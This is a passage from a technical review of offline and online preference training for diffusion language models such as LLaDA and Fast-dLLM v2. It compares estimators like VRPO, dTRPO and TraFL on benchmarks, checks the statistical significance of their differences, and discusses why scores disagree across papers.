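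SPG's upper bound doesn't explain this result, because SPG still reached 67.1% on Countdown when it used only the ELBO. Random masks within a block may have their own advantage, since they show the model the same answer in many states, while a recorded trajectory shows only one state per step. Zhao and colleagues found a similar benefit from varying the masks on the prompt. SPG's masks also follow the decoder's block order, so its states already resemble those the model visits during decoding. A recorded trajectory may therefore be useful for its general shape rather than the exact order of its tokens.

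### Trajectory locking

Training on sampled trajectories could also narrow what the model writes. Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, call this trajectory locking. If the reward depends only on the finished response, the objective doesn't depend on how the model divides a response's probability among the trajectories that lead to it. But training directly updates only the sampled trajectories. A trajectory that happens to be sampled more often gets more reinforcement, which makes it even more likely to be sampled again.

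The effect exists even without sampling noise, though it can be small. In the "New Zealand" example, the policy's two routes have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.18. Suppose training could adjust each route separately, and a single wrong trajectory had the remaining 0.62. If training followed the exact gradient until the right answer had a probability of 95%, the more common route's share of that probability would rise from 53% to 58%. Random sampling could make the imbalance much larger. Ahmadi and colleagues present locking as a mechanism that can occur in practice and don't claim to have proved that it must.

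A model provably can't produce more distinct solutions than it has trajectories. This limit is very loose, because the tokens of a 512-token response can be generated in 512! different orders. A model could lose all but one of these orders for every response and still produce just as many different responses. Autoregressive models and diffusion models with a fixed rule for choosing positions already have only one trajectory for each response.

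### The trajectory-balance remedy

The proposed remedy, TraFL, trains the policy towards the ideal policy of trajectory-level DPO. In this report's notation, the loss is

loss = [log (π_θ(τ | x) / π_ref(τ | x)) − r(x, y)/β + log Z(x)]²

A small additional network learns to estimate log Z(x) from the prompt. When the loss is at its minimum, the reward determines how much probability each response gets, and the reference policy determines how that probability is divided among the response's trajectories. TraFL uses the same formula as EMBR's basic loss but applies it to trajectories and trains on the model's own responses.

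The version that Ahmadi and colleagues trained doesn't control the trajectories. It replaces each log-probability with the average log-probability of the masked tokens in randomly masked copies of the finished response, using four pairs of complementary masks. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that this compares responses rather than paths. They also say that the score isn't a log-probability divided by the response's length, but on average it equals the ELBO divided by the length, because it differs from the ELBO estimator described earlier only in lacking the factor L. The loss therefore sets a target for the log-ratio per token. For a 200-token response, the total log-ratio is 200 times the value specified in the formula, so the pull towards the reference policy is much weaker than it appears.

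### Does the evidence show locking?

Ahmadi and colleagues generated 16 answers per problem and estimated Pass@5, the chance that at least one of five answers is correct. They compared TraFL with ESPO and JustGRPO, which trains the model in left-to-right order so that it can use ordinary GRPO. TraFL scored higher than LLaDA in all eight combinations of benchmark and response length, by two points on average. The largest gain was on MATH500 with 256-token responses, from 50.2% to 54.6%. ESPO scored lower than LLaDA in two combinations, and JustGRPO in several.

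A higher Pass@5 could come from better answers rather than more varied ones, so they also asked GPT-5.4 which of two sets of answers used a wider range of methods. The table counts only correct answers and shows the percentage of problems each side won; the rest were ties.

| Comparison | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| TraFL against LLaDA | 12.4 to 5.1 | 31.2 to 19.3 |
| ESPO against LLaDA | 7.5 to 10.0 | 31.1 to 34.0 |
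| TraFL against ESPO | 14.3 to 5.6 | 38.3 to 26.4 |

TraFL's correct answers were more varied than those of either alternative, and all four differences are statistically significant. But ESPO's correct answers were about as varied as LLaDA's, and they should have been clearly less varied if ordinary reward training had locked the model onto a few solutions. There is a sign of narrowing when wrong answers are included, with the judge preferring LLaDA's programs to ESPO's by 44.2% to 14.5%. Some of that narrowing may just be less variety among wrong answers.

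ESPO is also a poor test of the proposed mechanism. It masks finished responses at random, so its updates spread over many unmasking orders instead of reinforcing the sampled one. Locking onto sampled paths should be a greater risk for TraceRL and d2, which score the recorded trajectory, but Ahmadi and colleagues didn't test those methods or measure the variety of trajectories directly. Their results support the claim that TraFL preserves a range of solutions more strongly than the claim that other methods lose that range by locking onto sampled paths.

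For the same reason, it is unclear how much a frozen reference policy helps. Among the online methods, wd1 and SPG train without one, and TraceRL limits only the model's distance from the version that generated the latest responses. That version is updated during training, so small changes can add up to a large one. TraFL's results suggest that a fixed reference may be worth its extra forward passes when users will sample several answers. To prevent path locking, the penalty for moving away from the reference would have to apply to trajectories, because a penalty on finished responses does not depend on how the model reached them.

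### What carries over to preference data

Developers can't use TraceRL, d2-StepMerge or RLDF directly on preference data, because the responses in a dataset have no recorded trajectories. Training on preference data also has no direct counterpart to the importance ratio, but its log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy poses similar estimation problems. This log-ratio may be even harder to estimate, because the policy moves away from the frozen reference throughout training, whereas it is only ever a few updates away from the old policy.

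The estimators that use masked copies need only a finished text, so they are easier to adapt to offline preference training. Developers could use complementary masks for both responses in a preference pair, or mask one block at a time to match the decoder. They could also use SPG's mixture of bounds for the rejected response, but DPO would then have the missing-constant problem discussed earlier. The prompt masks from d1 would be easy to add, but their benefit came from reusing the same batch many times, and offline preference training often uses the data only once or twice.

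An experiment in the TraceRL paper suggests when reconstructing a trajectory is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues replayed 2,000 solutions written by Qwen2.5 models through a diffusion model to find the order in which it would fill in the tokens. They then trained on the resulting states with supervised fine-tuning and measured accuracy on MATH500.

| States used for training | Dream | SDAR, 4 billion parameters |
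|---|---|---|
| Replayed in the model's own order | 54.4 | 71.3 |
| Random masks within successive blocks | 53.4 | 70.4 |
| Random masks over the whole response | 45.1 | Not tested |

For Dream, the replayed order beat random masks over the whole response by nine points, although both runs processed the same number of tokens. Masking within successive blocks produced most of that gain but took twice as much computation as replay. For SDAR, which already generates in blocks of four tokens, replay added only 0.9 points at equal computation. These runs didn't use rejected responses or log-ratios, so the gains might differ in preference training. Still, the results suggest that reconstructed trajectories help LLaDA and Dream more than they help block-wise models, and that block-wise masks are worth trying first.

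## How much have instruction following and reasoning improved?

Offline preference training has made diffusion language models moderately better at following instructions and at grade-school maths. In before-and-after tests of LLaDA and Fast-dLLM v2, scores rose by 3 to 6 points on IFEval and by 1 to 5 on GSM8K. Scores on programming and harder maths improved less consistently. Most of the evidence comes from four studies of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two papers can report scores for the same original model that differ by more than the change from preference training.

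### What the tests measure

| Test | Task | How answers are scored |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow instructions such as a word limit or a required format | A program checks each instruction |
| Arena-Hard | Answer difficult requests from real users | A language model compares each answer with a baseline model's |
| MT-Bench | Hold conversations of more than one turn | A language model gives a score out of 10 |
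| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems | Comparison with the known answer |
| MATH | Solve competition problems | Comparison with the known answer |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science | Comparison with the known answer |
| HumanEval and MBPP | Write short Python functions | Running the code on test cases |
| LiveCodeBench | Solve programming contest problems | Running the code on test cases |

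MBPP+ extends MBPP with more test cases, as HumanEval+ does for HumanEval.

Arena-Hard scores are win rates, so they depend on the opponent. In version 0.1, the opponent is GPT-4-0314, an early GPT-4 model, according to *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026). Version 2.0 has 500 prompts on software engineering and mathematics and 250 on creative writing (*Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence*, 2026). Scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

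The choice of judge also matters, because different judges can rate the same answers differently. Researchers have used GPT-4-Turbo for version 0.1 and GPT-4.1 for version 2.0. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for length because judges tend to rate long answers higher.

### LLaDA before and after preference training

Zhu and colleagues made LLaDA 1.5 by training LLaDA with VRPO for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs. LLaDA 1.5 has become a standard offline baseline, and *Read the Trace, Steer the Path* (June 2026), a paper on online training, still compares against it. Zhang and colleagues retested LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 when they evaluated dTRPO. They used the "plus" versions of the two programming tests.

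| Test | Original paper | Gain | Re-test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 → 83.3 | 4.7 | 78.5 → 79.5 | 1.0 |
| MATH | 42.2 → 42.6 | 0.4 | 42.5 → 43.6 | 1.2 |
| GPQA | 33.3 → 36.9 | 3.6 | 19.2 → 19.2 | 0 |
| HumanEval | 49.4 → 52.4 | 3.0 | 34.1 → 39.0 | 4.9 |
| MBPP | 41.0 → 42.8 | 1.8 | 38.1 → 37.0 | −1.1 |
| IFEval | 62.2 → 66.2 | 4.0 | 53.2 → 59.5 | 6.3 |

Both sets of results show a clear improvement on IFEval, with a larger gain in the re-test. The results are less consistent on GSM8K, where the original gain corresponds to about 62 more correct answers out of 1,319 and the re-test gain to 13.

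The evaluation settings probably explain much of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues put four worked examples in each GSM8K prompt and used the best of three generation procedures for each task. Zhang and colleagues gave no examples and used one procedure throughout. That procedure saves time by reusing stored intermediate results, which is only an approximation for a long-span model such as LLaDA. The choice of procedure can greatly change LLaDA's scores, as its developers found on GSM8K. Picking the best of several procedures also tends to raise scores by luck.

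In the SPG experiments, which used 256-token responses, LLaDA 1.5 scored 3.3 points above LLaDA on GSM8K, a gain between the other two. LLaDA 1.5 scored higher in all three measurements, but the 4.7-point gain is the top of the range.

There is little sign of progress on competition maths. The gains on MATH were 0.4 and 1.2 points. The survey by Ma and colleagues lists third-party MATH500 scores of 35.8% for LLaDA 1.5 and 36.2% for LLaDA, a difference of two problems.

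On tests judged by a model, Zhu and colleagues report that scores rose from 10.0 to 14.3 on Arena-Hard and from 5.4 to 5.9 on AlignBench, a Chinese-language test scored out of 10. The MT-Bench score rose only slightly, from 7.2 to 7.3.

The version trained with a single mask per ELBO gives some idea of how much of the improvement comes from VRPO's noise reduction and how much from having preference data at all. It achieved 3.5 of the 4.3 points gained on Arena-Hard, but only 1.7 of 4.0 on IFEval and 1.5 of 4.7 on GSM8K. This fits Zhu and colleagues' remark that variance reduction brings limited benefits on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

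The training data is private, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment. Zhu and colleagues filtered out poor samples, ranked the rest with a reward model, and replaced some with responses from more advanced language models. LLaDA 1.5 may therefore have improved partly by imitating stronger models, not only by learning which of its own answers people prefer.

### Win rates from public data

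Jindal and colleagues used public datasets to test ELBO-KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad. They trained one version of LLaDA on about 13,500 examples from kto-mix-14k and another on 61,100 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, split into separate good and bad responses. GPT-4o mini then compared each version's answers with the original LLaDA's on held-out prompts from the same dataset. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference.

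| Answers compared with LLaDA's | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2% | 60.3% |
| The dataset's good responses | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| The dataset's bad responses | 47.3% | 40.0% |

The last two rows help put the win rates in perspective. On kto-mix-14k, the judge only slightly preferred LLaDA's answers to the responses the dataset labels as bad, so there was plenty of room for improvement. ELBO-KTO came close to the good responses on kto-mix-14k and matched them on UltraFeedback.

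ELBO-KTO also beat LLaDA 1.5 with far less data. Jindal and colleagues suggest that well-targeted data can be more efficient than a larger, broader dataset. They also note that the comparison is uneven, because their models trained on the same kinds of prompts as the test, while LLaDA 1.5 trained on a different mixture. Even with this advantage, ELBO-KTO led by only two points on UltraFeedback.

To check that the result didn't depend on one judge, they repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1 mini and got win rates of 63.8% and 62.2%. Cohen's kappa between the two judges was 0.56 on kto-mix-14k and 0.61 on UltraFeedback, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So the judges often disagreed about individual answers but produced nearly the same overall win rates.

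However, both judges are OpenAI models, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings. A model trained on those labels learns to write responses that GPT-4 would rate highly, and other OpenAI models then evaluate those responses. A judge from another developer, or a panel of people, would be a more independent check.

The version trained on UltraFeedback was also evaluated on tests with known answers. Its GSM8K score rose from 79.5% to 82.8%, or 43 more correct answers. Its other scores changed little: MMLU rose 0.6 points, GPQA rose 0.7, HellaSwag (a test of common sense) fell 0.8, and HumanEval did not change. The training seems to have made the answers more appealing without reducing the model's knowledge or programming ability.

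### The problem with EMBR's offline results

Shankar tested EMBR, which fits log-ratios to numerical rewards, on a fixed dataset for each task. Because Zhu and colleagues' data wasn't available, the datasets consisted of answers LLaDA generated during d1's online training, and their rewards. The results are hard to interpret because the offline table omits the untrained model and the response length. The LLaDA rows below come from the paper's separate table of online results.

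| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, 128 tokens | 68.7 | 26.0 | 26.8 |
| LLaDA, 256 tokens | 76.7 | 32.4 | 37.8 |
| LLaDA, 512 tokens | 78.2 | 36.2 | 45.8 |
| Offline DPO with the ELBO | 58.2 | 31.6 | 35.1 |
| Offline EMBR, basic loss | 65.5 | 34.0 | 36.3 |
| Offline EMBR, contrastive loss | 63.1 | 36.4 | 35.0 |
| Offline EMBR, upper-bound loss | 68.5 | 37.0 | 39.8 |

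The upper-bound version would not beat LLaDA on all three tests at any of the three lengths. With 128 tokens, it would match LLaDA on GSM8K and beat it by 11 to 13 points on MATH500 and HumanEval. With 256 tokens, it would gain a few points on MATH500 and HumanEval but lose eight on GSM8K. With 512 tokens, it would lose ten points on GSM8K and six on HumanEval.

DPO scored at least ten points below the untrained model on GSM8K at every length. Something probably went wrong in that run, because the training data came from a model that was improving at the task. EMBR's ten-point lead over DPO on GSM8K may therefore be due more to a weak baseline than to the value of an upper bound.

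Shankar's table also lists a VRPO score of 63.9% on GSM8K, attributed to Zhu and colleagues, with a note that their training data was different. But every version of VRPO that Zhu and colleagues tested scored above 80%, so the 63.9% shouldn't count as evidence about the method.

### One dataset, three estimators

Zhang and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they trained Fast-dLLM v2 on the same 500,000 preference pairs with each of VRPO, one-step DPO and dTRPO. The last column shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the autoregressive model that Fast-dLLM v2 is based on.

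| Test | Before | VRPO | One-step DPO | dTRPO | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 20.7 | 24.2 | 23.7 | 30.3 | 36.4 |
| GSM8K | 82.3 | 83.2 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 87.9 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 63.3 | 63.2 | 64.3 | 73.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 11.6 | 12.9 | 11.0 | 15.2 | 24.4 |
| MBPP+ | 51.6 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 51.6 | 67.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 59.1 | 57.3 | 51.8 | 63.4 | 74.4 |
| IFEval | 62.1 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 65.1 | 71.4 |
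| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 1.3 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 10.4 |
| MT-Bench | 3.2 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8.1 |

The choice of estimator made almost no difference to instruction following. The models trained with VRPO and dTRPO each satisfied 352 of IFEval's 541 prompts, and the model trained with one-step DPO satisfied 355. All three methods roughly doubled the MT-Bench score.

The estimator mattered more for programming. One-step DPO lowered the model's scores on all three programming tests, while dTRPO raised two and left MBPP+ unchanged. VRPO slightly raised the LiveCodeBench score and slightly lowered the other two.

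Maths falls between the two. Every method improved on MATH by three to four points, and dTRPO led the others by about one point. On GSM8K, dTRPO and one-step DPO were only eight problems apart.

### Are the differences larger than chance?

A test has a limited number of questions, so two equally good models will usually get different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. For scores p₁ and p₂ on n questions, treating the two sets of answers as independent, it is

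standard error = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

Zhang and colleagues used the Diamond set of GPQA, which has only 198 questions. dTRPO answered 60 correctly and VRPO 48. The standard error is

√[ 0.303 × 0.697/198 + 0.242 × 0.758/198 ] = 0.045

or 4.5 points. The lead of 6.1 points is only 1.4 standard errors, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 15. The score gives weak evidence that dTRPO is better than VRPO at these questions.

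The table below shows the same calculation for the other tests with right and wrong answers. The third column shows how many more questions dTRPO got right.

| Test | Questions | dTRPO's lead over VRPO | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 198 | 6.1 points (12) | 4.5 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.8 points (37) | 1.4 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 1.0 point (49) | 1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 | 2.3 points (24) | 1.5 |
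| MBPP+ | 378 | 1.1 points (4) | 3.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 6.1 points (10) | 5.4 |
| IFEval | 541 | 0 | 2.9 |

Only dTRPO's lead on GSM8K reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. The seven tests are more convincing together. dTRPO's average lead across them is 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so it is probably the better method in this setting.

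The formula is somewhat too cautious because both models answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones easy or hard. The comparison therefore depends on how many questions exactly one model got right. If there were 30 such GPQA questions, with dTRPO right on 21 and VRPO on 9, an imbalance this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If there were 60, split 36 to 24, the probability would be about 15%. Zhang and colleagues report only the totals, so the true probability is unknown.

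The formula leaves out variation between training runs, so in this respect it understates the uncertainty in the scores. Retraining with the data in a different order can change a score by a point or more, and each method has only one reported result.

Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%. Fast-dLLM v2 scored 20.7% before training, and fine-tuning on the ELBO alone lowered this to 12.6%. A model can do worse than guessing if some of its responses never reach an answer that the scoring program can recognise. Some of the improvement after preference training may therefore come from finishing answers in the required form rather than from getting better at science questions. dTRPO's 60 correct answers are only 1.7 standard errors above what guessing would give.

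### How fair was the comparison?

Using the same data and settings for every method removes the largest source of confusion in this literature, but it doesn't guarantee that each method performed as well as it could.

Zhang and colleagues gave all the methods the same forward passes and changed only the loss, so VRPO in their experiments uses one masked state per block instead of the eight masks per response that Zhu and colleagues used. The comparison is fair at equal compute, but it doesn't show whether VRPO would match the other methods with more compute. Zhu and colleagues got better results with more masks, which suggests it might.

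Some of one-step DPO's damage to programming could come from the scale of its preference score, rather than from predicting all the tokens at once. Zhang and colleagues describe one-step DPO as averaging the log-probabilities of the masked tokens, whereas dTRPO adds up log-ratios. Suppose β is 0.05, each response has 500 tokens, and the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses differ by 0.02 per token. Adding up gives a preference score of 0.5, while averaging gives 0.001. With scores that small, every pair gets almost the same weight, so the loss hardly distinguishes pairs the model already ranks correctly from pairs it ranks wrongly. The pull towards the reference policy also becomes very weak. Running one-step DPO with a much larger β would separate the two explanations.

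### Two scores for the same model

Zhang and colleagues report that Fast-dLLM v2 scored 1.26 on Arena-Hard before training in their main results, but 6.79 in a separate speed comparison. The score after dTRPO training is 7.41, so the gain is either 6.2 points or 0.6.

The lower score, 1.26, is more likely to be right. The higher one, 6.79, is identical to Dream's score in the main results, which suggests a copying error. The paper's text also reports a gain of 6.15 points, which matches 1.26, and the model's MT-Bench score before training was similarly poor. A correction would still be helpful, because the discrepancy affects the largest improvement in instruction following that the paper reports.

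Even with the lower score, longer answers may account for part of the improvement. Multiplying the average time per answer by the tokens per second in the speed comparison suggests that Arena-Hard answers grew from about 570 tokens to about 720 after training. Longer answers may be more complete, but they may also score higher because of the judge's bias toward length. Zhang and colleagues don't state whether they applied Arena-Hard's optional style correction.

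### How far behind is the autoregressive model?

On the seven tests that don't use a judge, Fast-dLLM v2 scored an average of 12.5 points below Qwen2.5 before preference training. dTRPO reduced the gap to 8.5 points and VRPO reduced it to 11.2. One-step DPO left it at 12.6, because its losses on programming cancelled its gains elsewhere.

The remaining gap varies by benchmark. dTRPO is within 2 points of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, but that benchmark is now so easy for these models that scores on it no longer reflect most of the difference between them. dTRPO is 9 points behind on MATH and LiveCodeBench, 11 on HumanEval+ and 16 on MBPP+.

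Zhang and colleagues call the remaining gaps on the judged tests nearly negligible, at 3.02% on Arena-Hard and 1.55% on MT-Bench. These are differences in points, and they look small partly because of the tests' scales. On Arena-Hard, a win rate of 7.4% is nearly 30% lower than one of 10.4%. On MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10, a gap of 1.55 is about half the total improvement from preference training.

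The dTRPO paper also compares its model with diffusion models that started from the newer Qwen3-8B. SDAR, which had no preference training, was 12.4 points behind Qwen3 on average. TraDo, which is SDAR after online training with TraceRL, was 8.9 points behind. dTRPO's gap is slightly smaller, at 8.5 points, only because it is measured against Qwen2.5, which is easier to match. SDAR scored higher than dTRPO on five of the seven tests, including MATH (74.2% against 64.3%).

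On IFEval, one of the two exceptions, SDAR scored 63.0% and TraDo 62.9%, compared with 65.1% for dTRPO. Online training on maths and code had raised TraDo's reasoning scores without helping it follow instructions, which is a reason to also keep a stage of general preference training.

dTRPO was not consistently faster than Qwen2.5 in these tests, although faster generation might have made its lower score acceptable. On GSM8K, dTRPO produced 38.8 tokens per second and Qwen2.5 produced 38.9, but dTRPO took longer per problem because its answers were longer. On Arena-Hard, dTRPO produced 29.9 tokens per second and Qwen2.5 produced 16.2. These tests didn't use parallel writing, which would probably make dTRPO faster but less accurate.

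### Why scores from different papers don't line up

The original LLaDA appears in three of these studies, which makes it possible to see how much the evaluation alone changes a score. On GSM8K and MATH the papers agree to within about a point. On other tests they don't:

- **GPQA:** 33.3% in Zhu and colleagues' tests, 29.0% in Jindal and colleagues' and 19.2% in Zhang and colleagues'.
- **HumanEval:** 49.4% in Zhu and colleagues' tests and 42.7% in Jindal and colleagues'.
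- **IFEval:** 62.2% in Zhu and colleagues' tests and 53.2% in Zhang and colleagues'.

The nine-point difference on IFEval is larger than any gain from preference training on that test. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Zhang and colleagues count the prompts in which a model follows every instruction, which is stricter than counting instructions individually. A model that follows two of three instructions in a prompt gets no credit under the stricter method and two-thirds under the other. On GPQA, the papers differ in the number of examples in the prompt and probably in the set of questions, since Jindal and colleagues' scores fit the main set of 448 questions rather than the Diamond set.

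Comparing a trained model from one paper with an untrained model from another can therefore mislead. For example, Zhu and colleagues report 62.2% on IFEval for the untrained LLaDA, while the trained LLaDA 1.5 scores only 59.5% in the re-test. Ma and colleagues' survey mixes results in this way, taking the best score each paper reports across its evaluation settings and adding third-party results where a paper has none. The survey is a convenient index to the literature, but its rankings aren't reliable evidence that one method beats another.

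Even with consistent scoring, IFEval covers only a fixed list of constraint types, and a model can learn those without becoming better at following instructions in general. IFBench, a newer test that *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* describes, adds 58 new constraint types and keeps training constraints separate from test constraints. The offline studies reported their gains only on IFEval.

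### Larger models, human judges and harmlessness

Developers have also used preference training on much larger models than these, such as LLaDA2.0 by Bie and colleagues. A finished model's scores reflect all of its training, so measuring the effect of the preference stage would require scores from just before and just after it, as in the studies of smaller models. The gain could be smaller in a large model that already follows instructions well, or larger if the model makes better use of the data.

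Offline methods have received much less attention than online ones. Ma and colleagues list 30 methods for training diffusion language models by reinforcement learning or preferences, up to August 2026, and put only LLaDA 1.5 and ELBO-KTO under human preference alignment. The list omits dTRPO, EMBR and SDPO. Zhang and colleagues' comparison from March 2026 appears to be the most recent to test several offline estimators on the same data.

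None of the four offline studies reports human evaluations. Their scores come from programs, known answers and language models, and some of the training labels also come from models. Jindal and colleagues list human evaluation as future work. The results so far show that diffusion language models can learn preferences similar to those of a judge model, but whether human users would notice the same improvement has not been tested.

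The studies also provide little evidence about harmlessness, which is a large part of why developers use preference training. Zhu and colleagues' data covers writing, dialogue, knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. Zhang and colleagues combine a general collection with maths and code. Jindal and colleagues mention signals from safety filters as a possible source of good and bad labels, but train on general preference data. None of the benchmarks in these studies tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests or resists attempts to get around its refusals.

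Results on helpfulness may not carry over to refusals. The first few words of a refusal largely determine the rest, and an autoregressive model always writes them first. A diffusion model can fill in later parts of a response before the opening, so a preference for refusing has to hold across many more partly written responses. An estimator that scores only a few of them could miss the ones where the model fails to refuse.
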